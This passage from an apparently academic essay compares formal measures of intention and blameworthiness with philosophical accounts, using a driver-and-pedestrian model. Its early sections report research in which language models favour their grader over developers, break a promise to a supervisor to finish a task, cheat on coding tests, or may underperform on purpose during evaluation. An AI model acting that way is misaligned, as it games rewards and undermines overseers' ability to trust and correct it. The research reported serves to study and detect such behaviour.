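The lower end of the scale is an agent that acts at random, whereas the intention quotient uses an agent that avoids the outcome as well as possible. The scale's upper end is the best that the agent being assessed could do. An attacker with too little training could therefore score high on this scale, though its intention quotient would be middling.

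To estimate what a model can do, Everitt and colleagues split a task into parts and test each one separately. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. They measured how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall a tower it would build with errors of that size. In March and April 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, none of which are still current. Most models performed below their abilities, often because they took too few measurements, and prompts encouraging them to try harder helped only a little.

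This design measures how much effort a model puts into a goal the researchers gave it, but it doesn't test whether the model has goals of its own. It also relies on the model doing its best on the separate parts. A model that held back there too would appear less able, and so more goal-directed, than it was.

### Checking actions against beliefs

An agent may also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to detect such mistakes in GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, as it navigated grids of walls and open squares. They trained a second network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstruction identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal near their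 true positions.

On average, 58 percent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of its failures came from an imprecise map of the grid and not from the lack of a goal. But in an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so even an unrelated map would make many mistakes look reasonable. The real grid also accounted for more of the model's moves overall, about 87 percent compared with 82.5 percent for the reconstruction. The researchers got a better fit when they allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal.

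A goal from training can also interfere with the one in the prompt. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of its attempts, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. These detours don't show whether the model was pursuing the key or was merely distracted by it, though an investigator who saw only the detours might conclude that it wanted the key.

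### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can change a model's beliefs, instead of reading them, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to test whether language models act to get high scores from their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developers, which is the same difficulty as with the hostile and hurried drivers.

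Telling a model in the prompt what its grader prefers doesn't work well, because the model may recognize the test and act accordingly. The researchers therefore trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, because the model might then have copied that behaviour.

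Changing beliefs about the grader alone was not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore set the two against each other. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader wants a feature and the developers want its opposite, and another copy to believe the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

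gap = rate of the feature when the grader wants it − rate when the developers want it.

A positive gap means the model's behaviour favours the grader. The researchers usually report the gap in log-odds, a scale on which changes remain visible when a rate is close to 0 or 100 percent.

They first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader.

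They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader on harmless questions of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The gaps changed much less when the conflict was between users, leadership and European law, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

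In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
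| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke the promise close to 87 percent of the time before the additional training. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. This is good evidence that the grader's approval was among its reasons for acting, since a model acting only on the leadership's wishes would have changed in the opposite direction. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

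Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also favoured the grader more than the original versions did. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had independently trained two such models. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

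The gap measures only the balance between two influences, so it could be zero for a model influenced equally by its grader and its developers. A zero could also mean that the model did not recall the documents during the task, which happened often in some environments. The method also assumes that the additional training changes only the intended beliefs, but Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models before and after it. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model.

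The experiment also doesn't show whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means, for example to avoid changes to some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Combining their method with Ward and colleagues' idea of a guarantee might separate the two. The documents would need to convince the model that the grader's scores could no longer affect it. A model that sought approval only to protect another goal would then have no reason to keep pleasing the grader, whereas one that valued approval for its own sake would continue to do so.

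## Which philosophical accounts of intention do the models capture?

The intention quotient treats an intention as the pursuit of a set of states. The causal definitions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Ward and colleagues treat it as acting for the sake of an outcome. Most philosophers require more. Some care about how agents would describe what they are doing, others about how their reasons led to the action or whether their intentions fit together. Each of these requirements can be used to test the formal models.

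### Intentional under a description

Anscombe counts an action as intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. People who did not know what they were doing can reject the question. Whether it applies depends on how we describe the action. *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, quotes the example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. His one action is intentional under the description "sawing a plank", but not under "sawing oak" or "sawing Smith's plank".

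Suppose the pedestrian at the crossing is the driver's landlord, and the driver has not recognized them. "Hitting a pedestrian" and "hitting the landlord" describe the same state, so they have the same quotient, which is 1 if the driver never brakes. But only the first could describe something the driver did intentionally.

An investigator could make the pedestrian's identity part of the state and test a counterfactual scenario in which the pedestrian is a stranger. If the driver doesn't brake for the stranger either, it was probably not singling out the landlord. But the quotient for hitting the landlord on the original trace would still be 1, because it depends on the driver's actions, not its knowledge. More detailed states don't help distinguish descriptions that are true in exactly the same circumstances. Singh notes in *Intentions* that no theory based on possible worlds can distinguish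 logically equivalent statements.

The causal definitions can give each description its own variable. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Louis runs over a pedestrian who is his uncle, and his model has one variable for the uncle and another for the pedestrian. But an investigator has to know which descriptions the agent uses, and the agent's policy doesn't contain them.

Anscombe also says that anyone who intends to do one thing in order to achieve another must treat "But if you do that, it won't happen" as incompatible with that intention. This suggests a test in which the investigator prevents the outcome if the agent goes ahead with the action. It is almost the reverse of the test Ward and colleagues use, which guarantees the outcome even if the agent does something else.

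Suppose the hostile, hurried and reluctant drivers, none of which brakes, learn that never braking would leave the pedestrian unharmed. The hostile driver's expected utility falls from 1 to 0. It would now do better by braking at every opportunity, which still gives it a 0.04 chance of a collision. The hurried driver's expected utility stays at 0 and the reluctant driver's rises from −0.5 to 0, so neither has a reason to start braking. These results agree with Ward and colleagues' definition, and they avoid the tie that kept their behavioural test from revealing the hostile driver's aim.

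This test can miss an intention when an agent has several. Alice donates to charity for three reasons, one of which is to reduce her taxes. If she learned that donating wouldn't reduce them, she would give up that intention but still donate.

Another of Anscombe's examples compares a shopper who carries a list with a detective who follows him and lists what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if a list doesn't match the basket, the shopper should change the contents of the basket, while the detective should change his list. An intention works like the shopper's list, and policies can provide evidence of this. If the pedestrian steps aside and the driver steers after them, the driver is correcting the world to fit a goal. The attacker in the traffic study had to make such corrections, but in the model of the crossing, the driver has nothing to correct.

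### Reasons that cause the action

For Donald Davidson, people act for a reason when their desire for something and their belief that an action will serve it cause them to take that action. Davidson also adopted the idea of descriptions, holding that an action is something an agent does that is "intentional under some description", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action.

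A person's reason for doing something can cause him to do it in a way that makes it unintentional. Davidson imagines a climber who is holding a companion on a rope. He wants to save himself and knows that he could do so by letting go. The thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that an intended action requires an alternative, and the climber had none by the time he let go. The same reply works for the quotient, because there is no scope of agency if only one action is possible. Frankfurt's cases, in which someone seems responsible despite having had no alternative, make the requirement of an alternative more controversial. But the modeller has to decide that the climber could not have held on, and so has to assume the difference between losing one's grip and opening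 one's hand, which a theory of action was supposed to explain.

Some philosophers try to rule out such deviant causes by requiring that the intention guide the action as it unfolds. An investigator can test for this guidance with counterfactual scenarios. For example, a driving program might work out how to hit a pedestrian and, in doing so, overload its processor so that the brakes stop responding. On the recorded trace, it behaves just like the non-braker. But if the pedestrian stepped aside, the overloaded car would carry straight on, whereas a deliberate attacker would steer after them. Such tests can expose some deviant causes, provided the model contains the states in which the difference would appear.

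Deviance can also arise after the agent has acted. Suppose an attacker swerves towards a pedestrian on the pavement, misses, and hits a lamp post, which falls on the pedestrian and kills them. Many people would hesitate to call this an intentional killing, because the death was a fluke. The quotient does not distinguish it from a killing that goes as planned, since every route into the target set counts equally.

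Ward and colleagues' definition can also count the fluke as intentional. Suppose the attacker gets 1 unit of utility if the pedestrian dies, and its only alternative is to stay harmlessly on the road. Swerving kills the pedestrian directly in 60 percent of settings and via the lamp post in another 1 percent, so it is worth 0.61. If the death were guaranteed only in the direct-hit settings, staying on the road would be worth 0.60, slightly less than swerving. The smallest sufficient set of settings must therefore include those where the lamp post kills the pedestrian, so the attacker intentionally causes that death too. The definition uses the attacker's own model, so the result changes only if the attacker had never considered this possibility.

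Davidson's early theory explained actions already under way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intention, he later accepted that someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book. The quotient handles some intentions of this kind well. It depends on the actions a policy will choose later, so the non-braker already scores 1 on an empty stretch of road.

But what an agent will do can differ from what it now intends. Suppose a driver decides in s1 to hit the pedestrian but abandons the plan in s2. Its policy and its quotient in s1, 0.38, are the same as the early braker's, so neither reflects the earlier intention.

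### Plans that have to fit together

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) starts with future intentions, which he describes as parts of plans that people use to coordinate what they do over time, a theme that Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals also develop. For plans to do this, a person's intentions need to be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs, so that the person could carry them all out if those beliefs were true. Desires don't have to meet this requirement. Bratman can reasonably want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today, knowing that there isn't time for both, but he can't reasonably intend to do both.

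He uses this requirement to attack what he calls the Simple View, that doing something intentionally always involves intending to do it. In his example, an ambidextrous player plays two video games, one with each hand. Each game has a target, and hitting either target earns a reward, but the games are linked so that nobody can hit both. Both targets are hard to hit, so the player tries for both at once and hits target 1.

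Bratman thinks the player hit target 1 intentionally. On the Simple View, the player must then have intended to hit it and, by symmetry, must also have intended to hit target 2. The player knew it was impossible to hit both targets, so having both intentions would be irrational, yet trying for both was sensible. Bratman concludes that the player did not strictly intend to hit target 1, even though hitting it was intentional.

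Bratman gives no probabilities, but we can add some. Say a player who aims at only one target hits it with probability 0.5, while a player who tries for both has a 0.3 chance of hitting each. If not playing is also an option, the figures for the player who tries for both are:

| Outcome | Player's probability | Pmax | Pmin | Scope of agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting target 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
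| Hitting target 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hitting one or the other | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Hitting both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

With the thresholds from the traffic study, the player shows evidence of intending to hit one target or the other, but not enough evidence of intending to hit either one in particular. This fits Bratman's account well. He suggests that the player may intend to hit one of the two, though the player may instead intend to try for each.

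The agreement depends on the numbers, however. If trying for both gave a 0.4 chance of hitting each target, both quotients would be 0.8. The player would then show evidence of intending to hit target 1 and of intending to hit target 2. Each quotient is calculated separately, so nothing ensures that the intentions they support are consistent with each other.

Some philosophers would not regard this as a mistake, since they think that the player does intend to hit each target and that this is rational. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, offers them a weaker rule. It forbids someone who intends one outcome from intending a second if they believe that *intending* the second would prevent the first. Believing that the two outcomes are incompatible is not enough to break the rule. In the video game, going for target 2 as well lowers the chance of hitting target 1 but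 doesn't remove it, so the player doesn't break the rule. If target 2 were so easy that anyone who aimed at it would hit it, intending to hit both would be irrational.

The quotient behaves much as Núñez's rule would require in that extreme case. A policy that is certain to hit target 2 has no chance of hitting target 1, so its quotient for target 1 is zero.

Other philosophers have proposed partial intentions, by analogy with partial beliefs. The player's two scores of 0.6 measure how much of what was possible the player did for each target. These scores can add up to 1.2 because someone can do most of what is possible for two rival goals. They do not fit the analogy with partial beliefs, because degrees of belief in two incompatible outcomes should not add up to more than 1.

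### Doing something intentionally without intending it

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, as in Bratman's account, the player who hits target 1 does so intentionally. Suppose a hit is worth 1 and the reference policy is not to play. Trying for both targets is worth 0.6. Guaranteeing the hits on target 1 makes not playing worth only 0.3, but guaranteeing the hits on both targets, each in the settings where the player would have hit it, makes not playing worth 0.6, the same as trying for both. The player therefore intentionally hits target 1 in some settings and target 2 in others, but never intentionally hits both in the same setting. The definition doesn't cover what the player intended beforehand, which Bratman considers the more basic question.

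Bratman contrasts the linked games with a case in which a player has one gun and can only fire in the general direction of two neighbouring targets. If this player hits target 1, they plausibly hit one of the targets intentionally, but not target 1 in particular. The probabilities, and therefore the quotients, could be the same in both cases. But in the linked games, the player watches each target separately, adjusts each hand to its own target, and stops on seeing that target 1 has been hit. A model that treats each game as a single choice leaves this out. A model with many small steps could include it, and an investigator could then move one target and see which hand responds.

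The difference between intending something and doing it intentionally also matters for side effects. Bratman imagines running a marathon in the belief that it will wear down his sneakers. He doesn't intend to wear them down, because he isn't disposed to look for ways of doing so. He does intend to get to the track by nine, so he will work out how to get there. We can therefore test whether an agent intends an outcome by blocking the usual route to it and seeing whether the agent looks for another.

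Even so, Bratman thinks the runner may wear down the sneakers *intentionally*. The case is clearest if the runner consciously notices the wear as he runs and the sneakers matter to him, perhaps as a family heirloom. Bratman leaves open whether both features are necessary.

If they are, the reluctant driver, which would rather not hit anyone, is a better candidate for having hit the pedestrian intentionally than the hurried one, which doesn't care. Neither kind of model draws this distinction.

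### Believing that one will succeed

"I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go" sounds odd. Philosophers including Paul Grice, Gilbert Harman and David Velleman explain this by saying that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. On this view, the player of the linked games intends only to try to hit target 1, because a player with a 0.3 chance of success would hardly expect to succeed.

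The quotient compares the agent's chance of success with the best chance available, so by design it omits how likely success is. Buying a lottery ticket is the best anyone can do to win the lottery, so it has a quotient of 1. Yet according to the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, few philosophers would accept that someone who thinks the odds are one in a million intends to win.

The agency threshold partly makes up for this. If scope of agency must be at least 0.5 and the quotient at least 0.75, the agent's probability of success must exceed Pmin by at least 0.5 × 0.75. A verdict of intention about a single state therefore requires a probability of success of at least 0.375. This isn't quite a belief requirement, because 0.375 is less than even odds and the probability comes from the investigator's model, not the agent's.

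There are also good reasons to doubt that intending requires such a belief. Davidson describes someone who presses hard on a pad to make ten carbon copies, without being sure that all ten are coming through. If they do, the person has made ten copies intentionally. Bratman intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but knows that he tends to go onto "automatic pilot" on his bike, so he doesn't believe that he will stop. Singh's chapter takes a middle position, in which an agent cannot intend what it believes will not happen but doesn't have to believe that it will succeed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require only that the agent consider the outcome possible.

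A weaker belief condition might require only that the agent think success more likely than not. Bratman objects that this would prevent intentions from combining into plans. Suppose someone takes on two unrelated tasks and believes they have a 0.6 chance of succeeding at each. They meet the condition for each task but not for the two together, since the chance of completing both is 0.36.

The quotient avoids this problem. If the highest achievable probability of success at either task is 0.6, and not trying guarantees failure, this person's quotient is 1 for each task and for completing both. But the scope of agency is 0.6 for each task and 0.36 for completing both. With a scope threshold of 0.5, there is enough evidence that the person intends to do each task, but not that they intend to do both.

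Another proposal in the literature is closer to the quotient because it also compares the agent's prospects with a baseline. It holds that forming an intention makes people more confident of success than they would otherwise be, even if they remain doubtful.

### Taking the intentional stance

These accounts all refer to something inside the agent, such as a reason, a plan or a belief. Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the basis of MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, we can ascribe beliefs and goals to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour, without having to find them inside it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a pragmatic strategy that implies nothing about the system's real nature.

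This account is the most favourable to behavioural measures. Ward and colleagues come close to it when they write that ascribing intent to a system is more appropriate the better we can model the system as maximizing utility. They add this because their behavioural definition would otherwise apply very widely, even to a thermostat, which stops heating a room that is guaranteed to stay warm.

The intentional stance still has to be useful, and a high intention quotient doesn't guarantee that. Knowing that the non-braker never brakes is enough to predict everything it does at the crossing, so adding that it wants to hit someone doesn't improve the prediction. But knowing what the attacker in the traffic study is after helps a great deal in predicting how it will respond to a moving pedestrian. Intention quotients are therefore more informative in models where pursuing the outcome requires different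 actions in different circumstances.

Observers can also describe a system as having intentions mostly because of how they interpret it. In the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot, people attribute understanding or intentions to a program because of superficial features of its language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that claims about artificial intentions need independent support, and warns that better performance could strengthen the effect. Measures based on what an agent does in varied circumstances provide some protection, because they don't depend on how the agent talks.

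### Double effect and the problem of closeness

The difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it matters most in the doctrine of double effect. This moral rule permits an action with both good and bad effects if the agent intends the good effects and does not intend the bad ones as an end or a means, and if the good outweighs the bad. Bratman's example, which Singh repeats, is a bomber who attacks a munitions plant knowing that the explosion will destroy the school next door. The bomber intends to destroy the plant but not the school.

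The intention quotient can't support the doctrine of double effect, because it doesn't distinguish intended harm from foreseen harm. If bombing the plant is certain to destroy the school, and the school would otherwise survive, the bomber's quotient is 1 for destroying the plant and for destroying the school. The causal definitions count the school's destruction as unintended, because the bomber would attack the plant even if the school were going to be destroyed anyway.

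But the causal definitions may separate intended effects from side effects too finely. Philippa Foot imagined a party of cave explorers trapped by rising water behind a large man stuck in the entrance. They could free themselves with dynamite, but it would be absurd for them to say that they intended only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect. His death seems too close to what they intended for that, and philosophers have struggled to say how close an effect must be to count as intended.

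Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's treatment of the loop trolley case has this problem, because the agent intends the death of the man on the side track only if the model has no separate variable for hitting him. They base the decision to include that variable on what the agent can imagine, so the verdict also depends on what the agent can imagine.

An agent that can picture the man surviving gets a more lenient verdict than one that can't, even if both are equally sure he will die. A machine with a very detailed model of the world would rarely count as intending to kill, because almost any death would have its own variable, separate from the impact that caused it.

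A probability threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because two harms can be equally certain even when one is closer to the chosen means. If every effect that is certain to follow from those means counted as part of them, the death of the man in the cave would count, but so would the destruction of the school, which was just as certain.

The problem disappears if the death itself is useful. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's variants, the man on the side track is about to blow up ten other people. If each death lowers the agent's utility by 1, pulling the lever has a utility of −1 and doing nothing has a utility of −15. Guaranteeing the man's death raises the utility of doing nothing to −6, and guaranteeing the survival of the five raises it to −10. Only guaranteeing both raises it to −1, the same as pulling the lever. The agent therefore intended both to kill the man and to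 save the five.

### What people call intentional

Ordinary judgements don't follow either kind of model. In a 2003 study, Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who approves a new programme to increase profits. Some read that the programme would also harm the environment, others that it would help the environment. In both versions, the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money. Of those who read about the harm, 82 percent said he harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 percent of the others said he helped it intentionally.

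If the environmental effect follows only when the programme goes ahead, the chairman's quotient is 1 in both versions. Under Ward and colleagues' causal definition, he intended neither effect, since he would have approved the programme anyway. The quotient matches most people's judgment about the harm, and the causal definition matches their judgment about the help. Each gives the same result in both versions because neither depends on whether the effect is good or bad.

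Ashton and Franklin describe the Knobe effect as a bias in an otherwise widely shared concept of intention. If so, a formal model need not reproduce it. Bratman's theory allows a different explanation. He suggests that our interest in holding people responsible may influence which actions we call intentional, without changing what we think they intended. The chairman could then harm the environment intentionally without having intended to harm it. Knobe's results also bear on the question about side effects that Bratman left open, because most people call the harm intentional even though the chairman doesn't care about it.

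Experiments on moral dilemmas offer more support for the causal approach. In 2015, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied such dilemmas with a model of intention close to the definition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later gave. The later paper reports two of the findings. Participants were more likely to think it permissible to divert a trolley when more people were on the main track, and when the only person on that track was the agent's brother rather than a stranger.

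Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take this as evidence that people consider the agent's utilities, since saving a brother is presumably worth more to the agent. A follow-up model combined utilities and intentions to predict which actions people would permit, and the researchers tested it on many dilemmas. Both findings are about what is permissible, so they don't show that people would agree with the subtler verdicts, such as that the agent in the loop case intends to hit the man without intending to kill him.

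People also readily attribute intentions to machines. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user gives an AI system a harmless goal and the AI chooses harmful means, causing financial losses. Participants considered the AI more of a cause than the user, more to blame and better able to foresee the result. Intent or foreseeability came up in 26 percent of their explanations, and broken norms in 18 percent. But the AI also broke a norm and acted closer in time to the loss than the user did. Because the experiment used only one version of the story, it can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

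It is less clear how such judgements compare with those about people. Ashton and Franklin report only small differences in how far people ascribe intent to algorithms and to humans. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes mixed evidence on moral agency more broadly. People may judge an AI's mistakes more harshly because they expect it to be competent, but they seem less outraged when an AI discriminates than when a person does.

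These studies show how people talk about machines, and the ELIZA effect is a reason not to treat people's answers as evidence of what the machines intend. The studies still matter for anyone who presents a formal measure of intention to the public, because most people who are told that there is "evidence of intentional behaviour" will probably imagine something much closer to a human motive than to a ratio of probabilities.

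### Intention in a restricted sense

Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that "intention" has a complicated meaning in law and philosophy. They use it only for the state of the world that an agent plans towards, and claim only to find evidence of behaviour that fits such an intention. Several of the objections above therefore don't apply to their claim. For example, we can judge whether a car was heading for a collision without knowing whether it had any description of the pedestrian as a landlord.

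The restricted sense of intention is enough for some practical decisions. For example, an engineer can choose between the cautious driver and the attacker in the traffic study without first settling the problem of closeness.

The quotient can also be enough to defend an agent. Although a high quotient is compatible with harm as a mere side effect, as the hurried driver shows, a low quotient where there is plenty of agency is harder to reconcile with an intention to cause harm on any of these accounts. For Anscombe, the "primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and Bratman's player at least tries to hit both targets. If a competent and well-informed driver could easily have hit the pedestrian but consistently avoided them, it was not trying to hit them. This doesn't follow for a driver with a faulty sensor, which may avoid the very person it is trying to hit.

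The restricted sense is not enough when the wrong depends on what the agent believes. Ashton and Franklin cite research on the ordinary concept of deception, which involves presenting something one knows to be false and intending the other person to believe it. Two advisers might both tell a client that a worthless bond is safe, one lying and the other sincerely mistaken. If both do everything they can to convince the client, both have a quotient of 1 for getting the client to believe a falsehood, but only the liar is deceiving the client.

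## When could the agent have avoided the outcome, and what excuses it?

A driver can deserve blame for a collision that it never intended. The most natural defence is that the driver could not have avoided it. This defence relies on the principle of alternative possibilities, which is that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done something else. Until around 1970, both sides in debates about free will usually took this principle for granted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020).

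The principle fits everyday excuses. If Kurt steals John's lunch, we stop blaming him once we learn that a bully forced him to do it. There are also direct arguments for the principle. One is that if Kristin deserves blame for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it, and since nobody ought to do what they cannot do, she must have been able to refrain. This argument covers only blame, since people who deserve praise have already done what they ought to do. Another argument is a challenge to anyone who blames the agent to say what the agent should have done instead. If Trent coughs during a lecture because a bug flew into his mouth, he can ask the annoyed lecturer what he should have done.

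In a Markov decision process, the exact answer to Trent's question is that the agent should have followed a policy that attains Pmin. At the crossing, this means braking at every opportunity. A driver that does so still hits the pedestrian with probability 0.04, but no other policy would have made a collision less likely.

### A guarantee or a better chance

Applying the principle to a formal model requires a definition of "could have done otherwise". *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) follows several recent AI papers in using a strict one: the agent must have had a strategy that would have avoided the outcome whatever other agents did. In one example, a man braked at a yellow light and was struck by the lorry behind. In the paper's model, the lorry driver was not responsible, because the lorry would have hit the man even if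 its driver had braked. The man was responsible because he could have avoided the collision by driving on.

This result is odd, since the man braked to obey the law. It also depends on where the model starts, because the lorry driver could presumably have left a bigger gap a few seconds earlier. Defenders of the principle allow for such cases by tracing responsibility back to earlier choices. If Tom gets drunk and then can't stop himself from punching someone, we can still blame him, because he could have chosen not to drink. In an MDP, tracing means calculating Pmin from an earlier state. At the crossing, Pmin is 0.8 in s3 but only 0.04 in s1.

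Frankfurt (1969) named the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* but argued that it is false, although Jiang and Naumov describe it as his definition of responsibility. It is also not a definition, because it states only one requirement for responsibility. Someone who could have avoided an outcome may still have a different excuse.

The strict reading works badly when chance plays a part. No policy at the crossing guarantees the pedestrian's safety, so if responsibility required such a guarantee, even the hostile driver, which never brakes because it wants a collision, would not be responsible for causing one. Jiang and Naumov's own models avoid this problem because they contain no chance events.

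Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) mentions a weaker reading, which other researchers use for group decisions where few individuals can guarantee any outcome. On this reading, agents could have done otherwise if they did not take the action most effective at preventing the outcome. In an MDP, this means the agent's own probability of reaching the outcome is above Pmin. But this yes-or-no test treats a driver that raises the probability of a collision from 0.04 to 0.05 the same as one that raises it to 1.

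### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure how much difference another action would have made. They compare the agent's action, a, with each alternative, a′:

blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N.

Here δ is how much less likely the outcome would have been under a′, or zero if it would not have been less likely. The extra cost is how much more a′ costs than a, or zero if it doesn't cost more. N is a number greater than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less costs matter. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. (The paper's comments on the definition print the two costs in the opposite order, but only the order used here fits its examples.)

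An agent has a separate degree of blameworthiness for each outcome. Suppose six people will die unless an agent pulls a lever. If the agent pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will die only with probability 0.2. An agent that does nothing is not blameworthy for the five deaths. For the sixth, its degree of blameworthiness is 0.8 if pulling the lever has no drawbacks.

Blameworthiness in this technical sense applies to a particular outcome, not to the whole action. In the ordinary trolley problem, an agent that diverts the trolley towards one man to save five people is fully blameworthy for his death, although most people think it reasonable to pull the lever.

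Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow an action to be a strategy that unfolds over time, so we can apply their formula to policies. If costs don't matter and the agent's beliefs match the MDP, the highest value comes from a policy that attains Pmin. Therefore

degree of blameworthiness = Pπ − Pmin = scope of agency × intention quotient.

The second step follows because the quotient is defined as Pπ − Pmin divided by the scope of agency. It is therefore the agent's blameworthiness as a share of the maximum possible for any agent in its position.

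This explains why an agent's blameworthiness may not match the evidence of its intention. In s3, the non-braker has a quotient of 1, but its blameworthiness is only 0.2 because braking would probably have failed. The early braker's quotient for the whole trace is 0.20, which is evidence that it did not intend a collision. But its blameworthiness in s1 is 0.36, because it is ten times as likely to hit the pedestrian as the safest driver.

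Blame can also be divided among a driver's individual decisions. Suppose that, after each decision, the driver behaved as safely as possible. Driving on in s1 would then raise the probability of a collision from 0.04 to 0.4. Driving on in s2 would raise it from 0.4 to 0.8, and driving on in s3 from 0.8 to 1. Adding up the increases that a driver causes gives its blameworthiness in s1:

| | Decision in s1 | Decision in s2 | Decision in s3 | Total |
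|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-braker | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Late braker | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Early braker | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Always brakes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The increase at each state is weighted by how often the driver reaches it. An empty stretch of road before s1 would add nothing to the total, because the driver has no decision to make there. The total therefore avoids a problem with the trace quotient, which can rise when the recording starts earlier.

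### What braking costs

The cost term accounts for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom's life only by sacrificing his own. His sacrifice would have made the greatest possible difference to whether Tom died, but we don't usually blame people for not giving up their lives. If N is only slightly larger than the cost of Bob's life, his blameworthiness is close to zero.

Suppose each use of the brakes at the crossing costs a driver 1 unit of delay. The expected cost is 0 for the non-braker, 1 for the late braker, 1.5 for the early braker and 1.15 for a driver that always brakes. The table shows how blameworthiness in s1 depends on N, the extra cost that would reduce blame to zero.

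| | Costs ignored | N = 10 | N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-braker | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Late braker | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Early braker | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

When N is 10, comparing the non-braker with the safest policy gives it a blame of 0.96 × (10 − 1.15) / 10, or about 0.85. When N is 2, the relevant comparison is with a driver that brakes only in s1, which hits the pedestrian with probability 0.1 at a cost of 1. This gives the non-braker a blame of 0.9 × (2 − 1) / 2, or 0.45. The early braker's blame is not reduced, because braking in s1 would have been safer and, on average, quicker.

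The late braker is more blameworthy than the non-braker when N is 2, but the order reverses at an N of about 5. The late braker can be blamed more because the formula counts only the *extra* cost of a safer policy. It already accepts one delay, so braking earlier would add little. The non-braker accepts none, so a safer policy would add more, and the formula reduces its blame further. A driver could therefore reduce its blame by never braking.

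Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to depend on the situation. With a life at stake, a reasonable N would far outweigh a few delays, and the driver who doesn't brake would again be the most blameworthy. But the formula doesn't set N, so someone has to judge how much delay could excuse a driver for putting a pedestrian at risk.

### Excuses

A driver can say that the collision was unavoidable. Its blameworthiness is zero if its probability of a collision equals Pmin, the lowest achievable, either because it had no scope of agency or because it used the scope it had as well as possible. The second excuse applies to the driver that always brakes, whose scope of agency in s1 is 0.96.

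An agent can admit that there was an alternative but say that it was too much to ask, as in the standard example of coercion. When a mugger threatens to kill Keyne unless he hands over his wallet, it is unclear whether Keyne could have refused. He could have moved his arm differently, but no reasonable person would have. A modeller can leave refusal out of the possible actions, which makes handing over the wallet unavoidable, or include it at a very high cost, which greatly reduces the blame. This choice affects intention more than blame, because under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, Keyne intended to hand over the wallet only if refusing was a possible action.

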